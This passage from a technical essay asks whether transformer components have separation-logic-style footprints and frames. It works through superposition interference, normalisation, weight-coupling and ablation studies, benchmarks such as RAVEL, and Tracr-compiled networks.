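| Direction | Affects what the neuron reads? | Changed by the neuron? | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | the footprint |
| 2 | no | yes | the footprint |
| 3 | no | no | the frame |
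| 4 | no | no | the frame |

We can complete the definition by having the neuron "fault" on any state that does not cover both r and w. The locality condition then holds with equality wherever the neuron does not fault, and automatically elsewhere, so the frame rule holds. By Raza and Gardner's theorem, the neuron's footprints are the smallest states on which it does not fault, which here are the states that cover only r, w and their combinations.

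The two requirements match a remark in *Frame problems and frame properties* (2014) that the frame rule "cuts both ways": a program leaves the rest of the heap unchanged, and the rest of the heap does not affect the program. For a neuron, w determines whether the first requirement holds and r determines whether the second does, so a direction can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

Perpendicular subspaces are convenient but sometimes stricter than necessary. If r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the neuron changes both entries of the stream by the same amount, so the second entry is not a frame. However, a later component that reads the difference between the entries gets the same number as before. If A can be any subspace that contains w and, together with F, completes the space, then w only has to lie outside F.

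We can check directly whether one neuron affects another, because the first changes what the second reads only if r₂·w₁ is not 0. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses a "coupling coefficient" to measure how well the directions that one component writes match those that another reads. For two neurons, it is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w₁ and r₂, which is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line.

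By this test, neurons with overlapping footprints do not always interfere. Two neurons can read the same direction, just as two threads can each read a cell with half the permission. They can also write to the same direction, just as the two threads in the shared-counter example add to the same cell. The total then contains both contributions, and neither depends on the other.

### How many footprints fit?

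Some of GPT-2 small's components can have footprints much smaller than the stream. The table gives the maximum number of dimensions each can use at the current token's position, ignoring normalisation.

| Component | Reads | Writes | Smallest possible frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| one neuron | 1 | 1 | 766 |
| one attention head | 64 each for its query, keys and values | 64 | 512 |
| a whole MLP layer | 768 | 768 | 0 |

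At earlier positions, a head reads only keys and values and writes nothing, so its frame there has at least 640 dimensions.

An MLP layer can read all 768 dimensions because it has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The neurons' weights could all lie in a small subspace, but the architecture doesn't require this, so a proof about the whole layer might have to mention the entire vector.

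Even the smaller footprints cannot all be separate, because the stream has too few dimensions. If each head uses all 256 of its dimensions, only three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads can have separate footprints. If each neuron uses two dimensions, only 384 of the model's 36,864 neurons can. Elhage and colleagues make a similar calculation for a network with 50 layers. At the middle of that network, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

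Components can also reuse dimensions at different times, as programs reuse memory. A component in layer 8 could use a direction that one in layer 2 needed, provided that no later component needs the old content and that either something clears it or the components that read the direction work correctly despite it. The limits of three heads and 384 neurons apply only to components that need their footprints at the same time.

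### Normalisation

Before every attention layer and MLP layer, a transformer rescales the vector that the components read. Many newer models divide it by its root-mean-square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared entries. With r = (1, 0, 0, 0), this has the following effect:

| Stream | RMS | Vector after division | What the neuron reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
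| (2, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |

The added vector is perpendicular to r but still halves the value the neuron reads. The neuron doesn't change the vector, because the network rescales only a copy of the stream, so the frame rule fails in only one direction. GPT-2 also subtracts the average entry before rescaling, so the neuron would read about 1.7 without the added vector and 0 with it.

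Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it is equivalent to a fixed change of the weights "up to a variable scaling". This is reasonable for finding which directions a component responds to. In the RMS version, for instance, rescaling never turns a positive reading into a negative one. But the variable scaling breaks locality. If the neuron writes only when its reading is above 1.5, it writes something in the first row of the table and nothing in the second.

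One fix is to include the RMS in every component's footprint. It then plays the same role as the free set in Raza and Gardner's alternative model of memory. Every component depends on it and almost every write changes it, so no two components have separate footprints.

Another option is to accept small errors. A stream vector with 768 entries and an RMS of 1 has a length of about 27.7. If a component adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the RMS rises by only 1.6%, but it rises by 18% if the added vector points in the same direction as the stream. The small effects of many components can also add up to a large one.

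Attention has a similar problem across tokens, because a head's weights must add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the token's score. If one token has a score of 4 and nine others have a score of 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.86. With 99 other tokens instead of nine, it gets 0.36, although its vector and score are the same. A long stretch of irrelevant text can reduce what the head reads from the relevant token.

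### Zero is a value

The 99 tokens have this effect because a score of 0 is different from no score, just as a heap cell that contains 0 is different from an unallocated cell. The stream has no equivalent of an unallocated cell, so a component that reads a direction no component has written to still gets a number and continues.

The "fault" in the definition of a neuron's footprint therefore exists only in theory. Ownership of memory also exists only in proofs, but a verifier rejects any step that uses memory the program doesn't own. Ordinary training has no such check. If a neuron's input weights overlap slightly with directions outside its intended footprint, the network still runs, and the neuron's result changes slightly.

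Vectors can also cancel. If one component writes 3 in some direction and another writes −3, the result is the same as if neither had written. Raza and Gardner call this property negativity, and heaps do not have it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear parts of the stream by cancellation. For example, some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights.

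Clearing a direction in this way is less reliable than freeing a cell, which removes the cell whatever it contained. Suppose the direction contains 3, but interference makes the neuron read 3.2. The neuron then writes −3.2 and leaves −0.2, which later components can read.

### Directions that are almost perpendicular

Exact separation requires perpendicular directions, and GPT-2 small has room for at most 768 of them. Far more fit if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. Using more directions than dimensions is called superposition. The drawback is that each active direction slightly changes what other components read.

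For random directions, we can calculate the typical size of this interference. Wang shows that the squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has an average of exactly 1/d. In 768 dimensions, a single vector of length 1 therefore typically contributes about 0.036 to a reading along another direction. If 50 such vectors are active and their directions are independent, their squared contributions add up to 50/768 on average, and the typical interference is

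    √(50/768)  ≈  0.26

This compares with a reading of 1 from a vector of length 1 that points exactly along r. The interference depends on how many directions are active at once and not on how many exist:

| Active directions | Typical interference in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.51 |
| 768 | 1.00 |

With 12,288 dimensions, 50 active directions would produce interference of only 0.06. Superposition works best when the stream is wide and few directions are active at once. The directions in a trained network aren't random, so its interference could be smaller or larger than these figures.

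We can now write an approximate version of the locality condition. Assume that w is still perpendicular to the frame, and that g never changes by more than its input does, which is true of the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Then

    length of  f(a + b) − (f(a) + b)   ≤   |r·b| × length of w

In the example with 50 active directions, the frame typically changes the neuron's result by no more than 0.26 times the length of w.

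A neuron can remove some of this error if it has a threshold. Suppose it writes only when its reading is above 0.5, and the interference is roughly normally distributed. Interference alone then exceeds the threshold about 2.5% of the time, so in a layer with 3,072 such neurons, about 77 would activate by mistake at each token. Raising the threshold to 1 would reduce this to about one mistaken activation every seven tokens, but a genuine reading of 1 would no longer activate the neuron.

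In the worst case, all 50 vectors would push the reading in the same direction by 0.036 each, for a total of 1.8, which is more than the genuine reading. Random directions rarely line up like this, but a proof has to cover every combination the definitions allow, so a proof that used only these cosines could not show that the genuine reading is always larger.

### What happens over many layers?

Errors matter more if they grow from layer to layer. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses the matrix I + R to describe how a layer responds to a small change in the residual stream. The identity matrix I passes the change on unchanged, and R describes how the layer's own additions respond to it. So an error in the stream persists by default, like any other content.

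Suppose each layer adds a new error of length at most 0.01, and its additions change by at most c times the length of any error that it receives. If eₙ is the largest possible error after n layers, then

    eₙ₊₁  =  (1 + c) eₙ + 0.01

After 12 layers, the bound is:

| c | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 41 |

The last figure is useless as a guarantee, and this simple bound is probably far too pessimistic for most inputs, because it assumes that the errors always point in the direction the next layer amplifies most. If c is 0 and the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.035. A layer can also shrink errors, for example if its additions point against them. If every layer removed half of the error it received, the total would never exceed 0.02.

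How errors build up therefore depends on the weights and inputs, not just on the directions being nearly perpendicular. The frame rule for programs is exact, so it introduces no errors that could build up. A proof about a kernel can apply it to thousands of instructions in a row, and the frame is unchanged at the end.

### Proofs and measurements

We can check from the weights alone whether r·b is exactly 0 for every b in a proposed frame. The answer holds for every text, though the check doesn't account for normalisation. If r·b is only close to 0, the amount of interference also depends on which directions are active, so researchers usually have to run the network on a sample of texts.

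One measurement adapts the test in *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning*, which takes the average squared gradient of a result with respect to parameters that the calculation should not use. For activations, we would measure how much a component's output changes when we slightly change the stream along the frame. For our neuron, this rate of change is g′(r·x)(r·b) times w, where g′ is the slope of g. A small average means little interference overall on the sampled texts, but a few rare texts could still have a lot of interference.

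If a researcher checks 10,000 independently chosen token positions and finds no interference above some limit, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 positions in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation is valid only for future texts that resemble the sampled ones.

The essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* calls for stronger guarantees, for example that a certain part of a network cannot activate a forbidden feature on any input in a given domain. Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove this, so a proof requires formal methods like those used for programs. The proof could leave out everything in the frame if the footprint were exact. With an approximate footprint, it would also have to bound the interference on every input in the domain, including inputs that produce rare combinations of active directions.

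### Do explanations of the parts explain the whole?

Researchers have also proposed axioms for when explanations of a network's parts combine into an explanation of the whole. Each part has a simplified description and a way to translate between activations and the values in that description. The axioms require more than each description looking right by itself.

Suppose we describe one component as writing 1 if a sentence is a question and 0 if it is not. It actually writes 0.9 or 0.1, which we round to 1 or 0 when we test the description. We describe the next component as passing on any 1 it receives, and it does so when we test it with an input of exactly 1. But it responds only to values above 0.95, so it never passes on the 0.9 that the first component writes, even though both descriptions passed their tests.

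A test of how the parts combine can catch this mistake in two ways, both of which work here. It can check the second description on the activations that the first component actually produces, or it can replace 0.9 with the described value, 1, and check whether the network's final output changes.

If the descriptions of 12 successive parts each fail on at most 1% of the real activations they receive, the combined description fails on at most 12% of texts. This bound, unlike the earlier one on errors in the stream, does not grow faster when a layer amplifies errors, because the tests use activations that already contain earlier layers' errors.

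But the result applies only to the network the researchers tested. If further training changes one component, later components receive different activations, and the researchers have to retest their descriptions. With an exact frame rule, a proof about a component would remain valid as long as that component kept its weights and the changes affected only its frame.

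## Do the components of trained transformers have such footprints?

Every attention head in GPT-2 small has a large frame, because it can use at most 256 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions at the current token. But local reasoning also requires that the directions one component changes lie in the frames of the other components. Researchers have examined this by comparing the weights of trained models and by changing activations while a model runs.

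### How closely do components' directions match?

Wang calculated the coupling coefficient for every component and every later component that it could affect, in seven models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small alone has 633 million such pairs. For two neurons, the coefficient C is the cosine described earlier. A head reads and writes along many directions at once, so its coefficient combines many cosines:

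    C²  =  the sum of  p × q × cos²θ  over all pairs of directions

Here q is the share of the writer's squared output weights in one of its directions, p is the share of the reader's squared input weights in one of its own directions, and θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose the stream has four dimensions. The writer has 80% of its squared weight on direction 1 and 20% on direction 2, and the reader has 50% each on directions 1 and 3. They share only direction 1, so C² = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

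As with neurons, C is 0 only if all of the writer's directions are perpendicular to all of the reader's.

For random directions in d dimensions, C² again averages 1/d, because the squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. This chance level is 0.25 in the example and 0.0013 in GPT-2 small. Heads would still interfere somewhat at this level, because a head computes its keys from a 64-dimensional subspace, which contains on average 64/768, or 1/12, of the squared length of a random vector. A head with random weights would therefore typically pick up about 29% of the length of anything another head wrote.

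Wang counted a pair as far from chance if its C² was at least two standard deviations above or below the chance level. The table gives the shares of head pairs that were far above and far below chance, separately for whether the later head uses what it reads for keys, queries or values.

| Model | Keys: above / below | Queries: above / below | Values: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, before training | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
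| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In each of the seven models, 70–89% of the head pairs are far from chance, averaged over keys, queries and values. So training arranges the heads' directions systematically, and for values it mostly moves them apart.

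The two kinds of structure also appear at different times in training. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of Pythia-160m's head pairs were above chance for keys and none were below. Pairs below chance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their share kept growing until the end of training, when it reached 27% for keys and 63% for values. Wang does not settle why so many pairs are below chance for values.

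Coupling below chance is a tendency towards separation, but it does not make two footprints disjoint. Wang reports that for one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, perfectly perpendicular subspaces would be 36 standard deviations below chance. The typical below-chance pair in that model is only 7 to 10 below. On the same scale, a pair 8 standard deviations below chance would still have 28/36, or 78%, of the chance level of C². This is only a rough guide because the standard deviation differs from pair to pair, but it suggests that most of these heads still pick up much of what a random head would.

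The same caution applies to the high values. The pair in Wang's example is 15.7 standard deviations above chance, but its C² is only about 1.4 times the chance level.

Most neuron pairs have coefficients close to chance, but some are far higher. If the directions were random, about 14 of GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs would have a coefficient above 0.2. The trained model has 140,927, including 2,066 at 0.5 or more. On ordinary text, the paired neurons' activations in this last group have a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so the model does use these connections. The pairs above 0.2 make up only about 0.02% of the total, but the other pairs aren't separate either, because even chance-level contributions add up.

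### Narrow channels between heads

Elhage and colleagues introduced the coefficient for pairs of heads in 2021, but it was hard to interpret outside very small models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They got a much clearer result when they split each head's output matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction.

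The main example is the prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a "mover" head copies a name from the text, and several "inhibition" heads in earlier layers reduce its attention to the repeated name, "John". One of the 64 parts of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) was coupled to the mover head five standard deviations more strongly than the average for those parts. Removing the best-matched part of a single inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

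Merullo and colleagues then set the output of an inhibition head to different points along the single direction that one of its parts writes. One end of the line made the mover head avoid the first name, and the other end made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. So the channel between these heads needs only one dimension, and another channel, which carries information about repeated words, needs two. Both need far fewer than the 64 dimensions a head can write, which suggests that many more channels than heads could have separate directions. However, Merullo and colleagues found no such narrow channel for keys, and a head that uses one direction for this task may use the other 63 for something else.

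A narrow channel can also become crowded. In another test, a prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and asks for the missing one. Each position in the list has its own region in a small space formed by three directions that the inhibition heads write to. At around nine or ten objects, the regions become small and start to break up. When Merullo and colleagues moved the activations to the correct region by hand, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The difficulty comes from too many values in one channel, so it would remain even if no other component wrote to these three directions.

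A component's footprint includes every direction it can read, even weakly, but the coupling coefficient gives weakly read directions little weight. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses a measure, the projection kernel, that counts all directions equally. If two 64-dimensional subspaces share 10 axes and are otherwise perpendicular, their projection kernel is 10. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, it averages 64 × 64/768, or about 5.3.

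Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19, so the list of the most closely connected heads depends heavily on the measure. Both measures are 0 in exactly the same case, so they agree on which pairs are exactly separate.

### Removing heads and directions

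Weights show which effects are possible, not how much the model uses them. To test that, Wang removed parts of the models and measured their ability to copy. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model cannot predict the first block, but it can predict the second by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Heads that do this are called induction heads. In GPT-2 small, the average loss falls from 12.61 nats in the first block to 0.21 in the second. (The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.)

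Wang linked heads whose coupling was exceptionally high and used a standard algorithm to divide the network into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five known induction heads. Wang then froze groups of heads, so that each frozen head wrote its average output regardless of the text.

| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Copying removed | Copying removed by similar random groups | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
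|---|---|---|---|
| the 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| the other 25 heads in the community | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| all 30 heads | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

The weights alone were thus enough to identify a group of heads responsible for nearly all of the copying, including some that researchers had not recognised by their behaviour. Some of the rise in loss would occur even if the group only copied, since ordinary text also contains repetitions.

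However, the effects of freezing smaller groups of heads don't sum to the effect of freezing them all. Freezing one of the 25 other heads, which passes on information about the previous token, removes 1.9% of the copying. Freezing the remaining 24 removes 13.5%. Freezing all 25 removes 72.9%, far more than the sum of 15.4%. The heads can partly compensate for one another, so a test of one head may find almost no effect even if that head contributes to the copying. A specification based on such a test would hold only while the other heads could still compensate.

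In GPT-2 medium, freezing the five induction heads removes only 4.7% of the copying, while freezing a community of 47 heads removes 93.4%. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Freezing it removes 97.1% of the copying, compared with 2.9% for random groups of the same size from outside the community. This is good evidence that the community matters for copying, but it contains over 40% of the heads, so it is not a small component that one could reason about separately.

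Wang also looked for directions that copying depends on. The method finds the ten directions that the heads together read and write most strongly, then selects the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token itself. Wang then deleted these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final prediction.

| Model | Copying removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
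|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the copying and raised the loss by no more than 0.2. It is remarkable that so much depends on two particular directions out of as many as 4,096. When the loss rises by 1.3 nats, the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of 3.7, and when it rises by 9.7, by a factor of about 16,000. A model that assigned equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8, so the Pythia models can predict almost nothing after the deletion. If these two directions are part of the footprint of copying, they must also be part of the footprint of much else.

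### Changing one fact and keeping the others

A more direct test of a frame is to change one thing in the activations and check that other things stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. For a city, the facts are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a researcher believes that a certain subspace holds a city's continent. The model reads a prompt about Paris, and the researcher replaces the part of the activations in that subspace with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. In the notation of separation logic, the result should be:

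    {continent = Europe  *  language = French}
    replace the continent subspace
    {continent = Asia  *  language = French}

The benchmark checks the two halves with different prompts:

| Prompt | Answer before | Correct answer after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia | cause |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French | isolation |

The cause score is the share of cases in which the target fact changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share in which the other facts stay the same. These scores test a footprint for a piece of information, not for a head or neuron, and the answer depends on all the later components together.

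Huang and colleagues compared several methods for finding the subspaces in Llama2-7B. They gave each method an overall score by averaging its cause and isolation scores, separately for cities and other entities the method had not seen and for new prompts.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| replace the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
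| DAS trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent activations as combinations of a few features, without information about which facts interest the researcher. DAS uses that information to search for a subspace whose replacement changes the target fact, and its last version also penalises changes to other facts.

The best scores are modest. By the benchmark's definition, a replacement that did nothing would score about 50%, because its isolation score would be perfect and its cause score would be 0. The best method scores 10 to 16 percentage points higher. It uses a subspace with about 4% of the vector's dimensions, or roughly 160, so the information is fairly concentrated.

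Some pairs of facts separate much better than others. When DAS was trained only to change a city's continent, the replacement also changed its time zone in 62% of cases. Training on both scores largely fixed this. Language and continent can also be separated. But none of the five methods that learned from labelled examples could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The methods have different training objectives, so their shared failure probably reflects how the model stores the facts. It may be reasonable for the model to infer a city's language from its country, in which case changing the country should change the language too.

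The separation also depends on the layer. For a city's country, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a frame that works at one layer may not exist at an earlier one.

Finding the right place is laborious with the earlier methods, which have to try every layer and token. *HyperDAS* (2025) automates this search with a network that generates settings for another network, and also tests its results on RAVEL.

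Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included similar tests in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which covers five models and four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. DAS again did best at finding the variables that a model uses. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain entries of the activation vectors. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on this benchmark in which methods that used non-linear functions during training improved substantially on the earlier results.

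That improvement suggests that linear subspaces are too simple for some of the information. It may not bring us closer to a frame rule for components, because heads and neurons apply their input weights linearly. If separating two facts takes a nonlinear function, a component that reads one may still pick up part of the other.

### Searching for independent subspaces

The tests so far start with a fact that a person has chosen. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether the activations divide into separate subspaces without such a choice. They start from the observation that many features exclude each other. If the previous word is "the", it is not any other word, and if a sentence's subject is Alice, it is not Bob. But the previous word and the subject can vary independently.

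A small test network was trained to represent 40 features in a vector with only 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature per group was active at a time. After training, features in the same group overlapped, but the two groups were in perpendicular subspaces.

Their method searches for such subspaces using only activations. It rotates the space, cuts it into pieces, and adjusts the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each piece. Suppose the x–y plane holds one of three features and the z axis holds one of two others. In the x–y plane, all activations lie on three lines, so near neighbours are easy to find. If we cut the space into the x–z plane and the y axis instead, the activations spread over the whole x–z plane and are further apart. The method also merges two pieces if one still gives too much information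 about the other.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 small by replacing one subspace at a time and measuring how much a known piece of information changed. They scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 (equal across all subspaces) to 1 (entirely in one). The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces and 0.38 for the better of two versions of principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. They also report evidence that models with 2 billion parameters use separate subspaces for facts from the prompt and facts learned in training.

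This is some of the best evidence for natural divisions in the stream. It resembles the probabilistic separation logics described earlier, in which two parts of a state are separate if they are statistically independent. But the method always produces perpendicular subspaces, so the fact that they are perpendicular is not a finding. A head may still read from several subspaces at once. Huang and Hahn propose using the weights to work out which subspaces each head reads and writes, which would give something close to a list of footprints.

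### When replacing a subspace misleads

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda warned in 2023 that a replacement can have the intended effect even if the model does not normally use the subspace in that way. An example with two dimensions shows how. Suppose the first entry of the stream is 1 for Paris and −1 for Tokyo, but no later component reads it. The second entry is 0 for both cities, and a later component would respond if it changed. Now replace the part of the Paris vector that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1):

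| | Vector | Part along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Tokyo | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Paris with Tokyo's diagonal part | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The second entry is now −1, and the later component responds. Only the first entry contains information about the city, and only the second affects the model's answer, so the diagonal does not carry that information to the answer. The experiment seems to show that it does because the replacement connected the two entries by creating a vector that neither city produces.

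A method like DAS searches for a direction that gives the desired effect, so it can find such a diagonal. A high isolation score would not rule this out, because the later component might affect only the target fact.

Merullo and colleagues took the warning into account when they tested their channel for names. Replacing it removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and changed the answer in 35% of cases. Replacing a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the same effect removed 111.5% of the preference, which means it reversed on average, and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases. Merullo and colleagues instead found their directions in the weights that connect the two heads, so a path between the heads certainly existed. Combining this evidence from the weights with the results of the replacement makes the illusion much less likely.

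### Why exact footprints are unlikely

Superposition gives a general reason to expect overlap. A network that can represent more features can usually predict text better, so training favors storing more features than the stream has dimensions, despite the resulting interference.

The interference can disappear if the features never occur together. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each feature's reader takes the dot product with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with 0.

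| Active features | Dot products | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readers' outputs are all correct, even though no two of the directions are perpendicular. When two features are active, both readings fall by half. So a kind of frame property can hold exactly, but only under the precondition that the features never occur together. A proof would have to establish that precondition for every text, and nothing in the network enforces it.

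The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Superposition is well established in small test networks, but it can't be checked directly in a large model because nobody has a complete list of such a model's features.

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into them, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated kinds of features. The footprint of such a neuron would have to cover all of its roles, even if a given text involves only one. A better unit might have a smaller footprint, but the unit itself would be spread over many heads and neurons.

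Networks trained on a single task can be much more compact. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97. Before the network learned the general rule, each weight matrix needed at least 27 to 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values. Afterwards, 8 to 13 were enough. A language model has far more to represent, so this is weak evidence about its footprints.

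Their work also shows that tests that look only at the final answer can miss changes in the outputs. In a simpler network for the same task, 65 of 128 directions were enough to keep nearly all the answers correct, but keeping the outputs within 10% took 122 to 127. The other 63 directions still affected the outputs, though not enough to change which answer came first. RAVEL's isolation score also checks only the answer, so it can miss such changes.

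### Why approximate footprints might be enough

If later layers ignore small changes, some interference is harmless. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the model with mixtures of the two,

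    A + α(B − A)    for α from 0 to 1

and measured how far the activations after the last layer moved from their original values.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As α increased from 0 to 1, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped sharply, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They found the same pattern in the median of 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from books. In models with random weights, the change was nearly linear. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

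So trained models seem to correct small errors, at least in some directions. In the earlier calculation of how errors build up over layers, this is the case where layers shrink errors instead of amplifying them. A component could then have a useful footprint even if other components disturbed it slightly, as long as they did not push the activations out of their region.

But near a boundary, a small disturbance can have a large effect. The experiments also test only some changes, mainly those towards activations from another prompt, and the median can be flat even when some individual pairs are not. When two prompts had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed roughly in proportion to α. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as movement within one region, but the change also means that the model doesn't remove every small difference.

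A stable region could support an approximate frame rule if we knew the distance from an activation to the nearest boundary and could show that interference was always smaller than that distance. Janiak and colleagues did not measure the size of the regions directly, and Wang's map shows possible connections between components but not the interference that a particular text produces.

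## Can a network be built so that its components have footprints?

Ordinary training doesn't give any component exclusive use of a direction in the residual stream, but a network's designer can impose separation in advance, as Rust does for memory. The strictest method is to produce the network's weights with a compiler instead of training them.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates small programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Operations on each token separately become MLP layers, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads. Tracr gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of all other variables, and reserves them for that variable throughout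 the network. It also leaves out normalisation.

This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

    is_x       = (tokens == "x")                // 1 for an x, otherwise 0
    prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)   // this position and all earlier ones
    frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)         // the average of is_x over them

The compiled network has a stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. One MLP layer and one head do all the work:

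| Component | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | the token, the constant | is_x |
| attention head | positions (as query and key), is_x (as value), the constant, the marker for the start of the text | frac_prevs |

For the text "x a c x", they write these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The only direction that one component writes and the other reads is is_x, as the program requires. All other directions are in a component's frame, so we can add facts about them to a triple:

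    {token = x * is_x = 0 * position = p}
    MLP layer
    {token = x * is_x = 1 * position = p}

Irrelevant tokens can't dilute the head's result, because Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100. This gives a token that the program selects about 10⁴³ times the weight of one it doesn't select.

This separation requires many dimensions. A variable keeps its directions even in layers that no longer use it, like a program that never frees memory. Checking two conditions in one head requires still more dimensions, because the program must first combine variables into pairs. Two variables with 10 values each take up 20 dimensions in total, and a variable for the pair takes up another 100. Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile a full language model with Tracr.

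Lindner and colleagues then tested whether the separation survives in a narrower stream. They trained a single matrix to compress the 14 dimensions into fewer and left the other weights unchanged. The training rewarded correct answers and similarity to the original network's activations. Six dimensions were enough for the network to work as well as before. With eight, the variables that matter most, such as is_x and frac_prevs, mostly kept separate dimensions. The network dropped the directions for irrelevant letters and stored the positions in directions that were no longer perpendicular. The direction for is_x also overlapped with the one for the token "x", which carries almost the same information.

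For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network still got nearly every answer right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. To store a number's target position, the original network used a separate direction for each position, whereas the compressed one seems to have used a single direction and varied the size of the value. A proof about the original components would therefore not apply to the compressed network.

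### Learning programs with fixed slots

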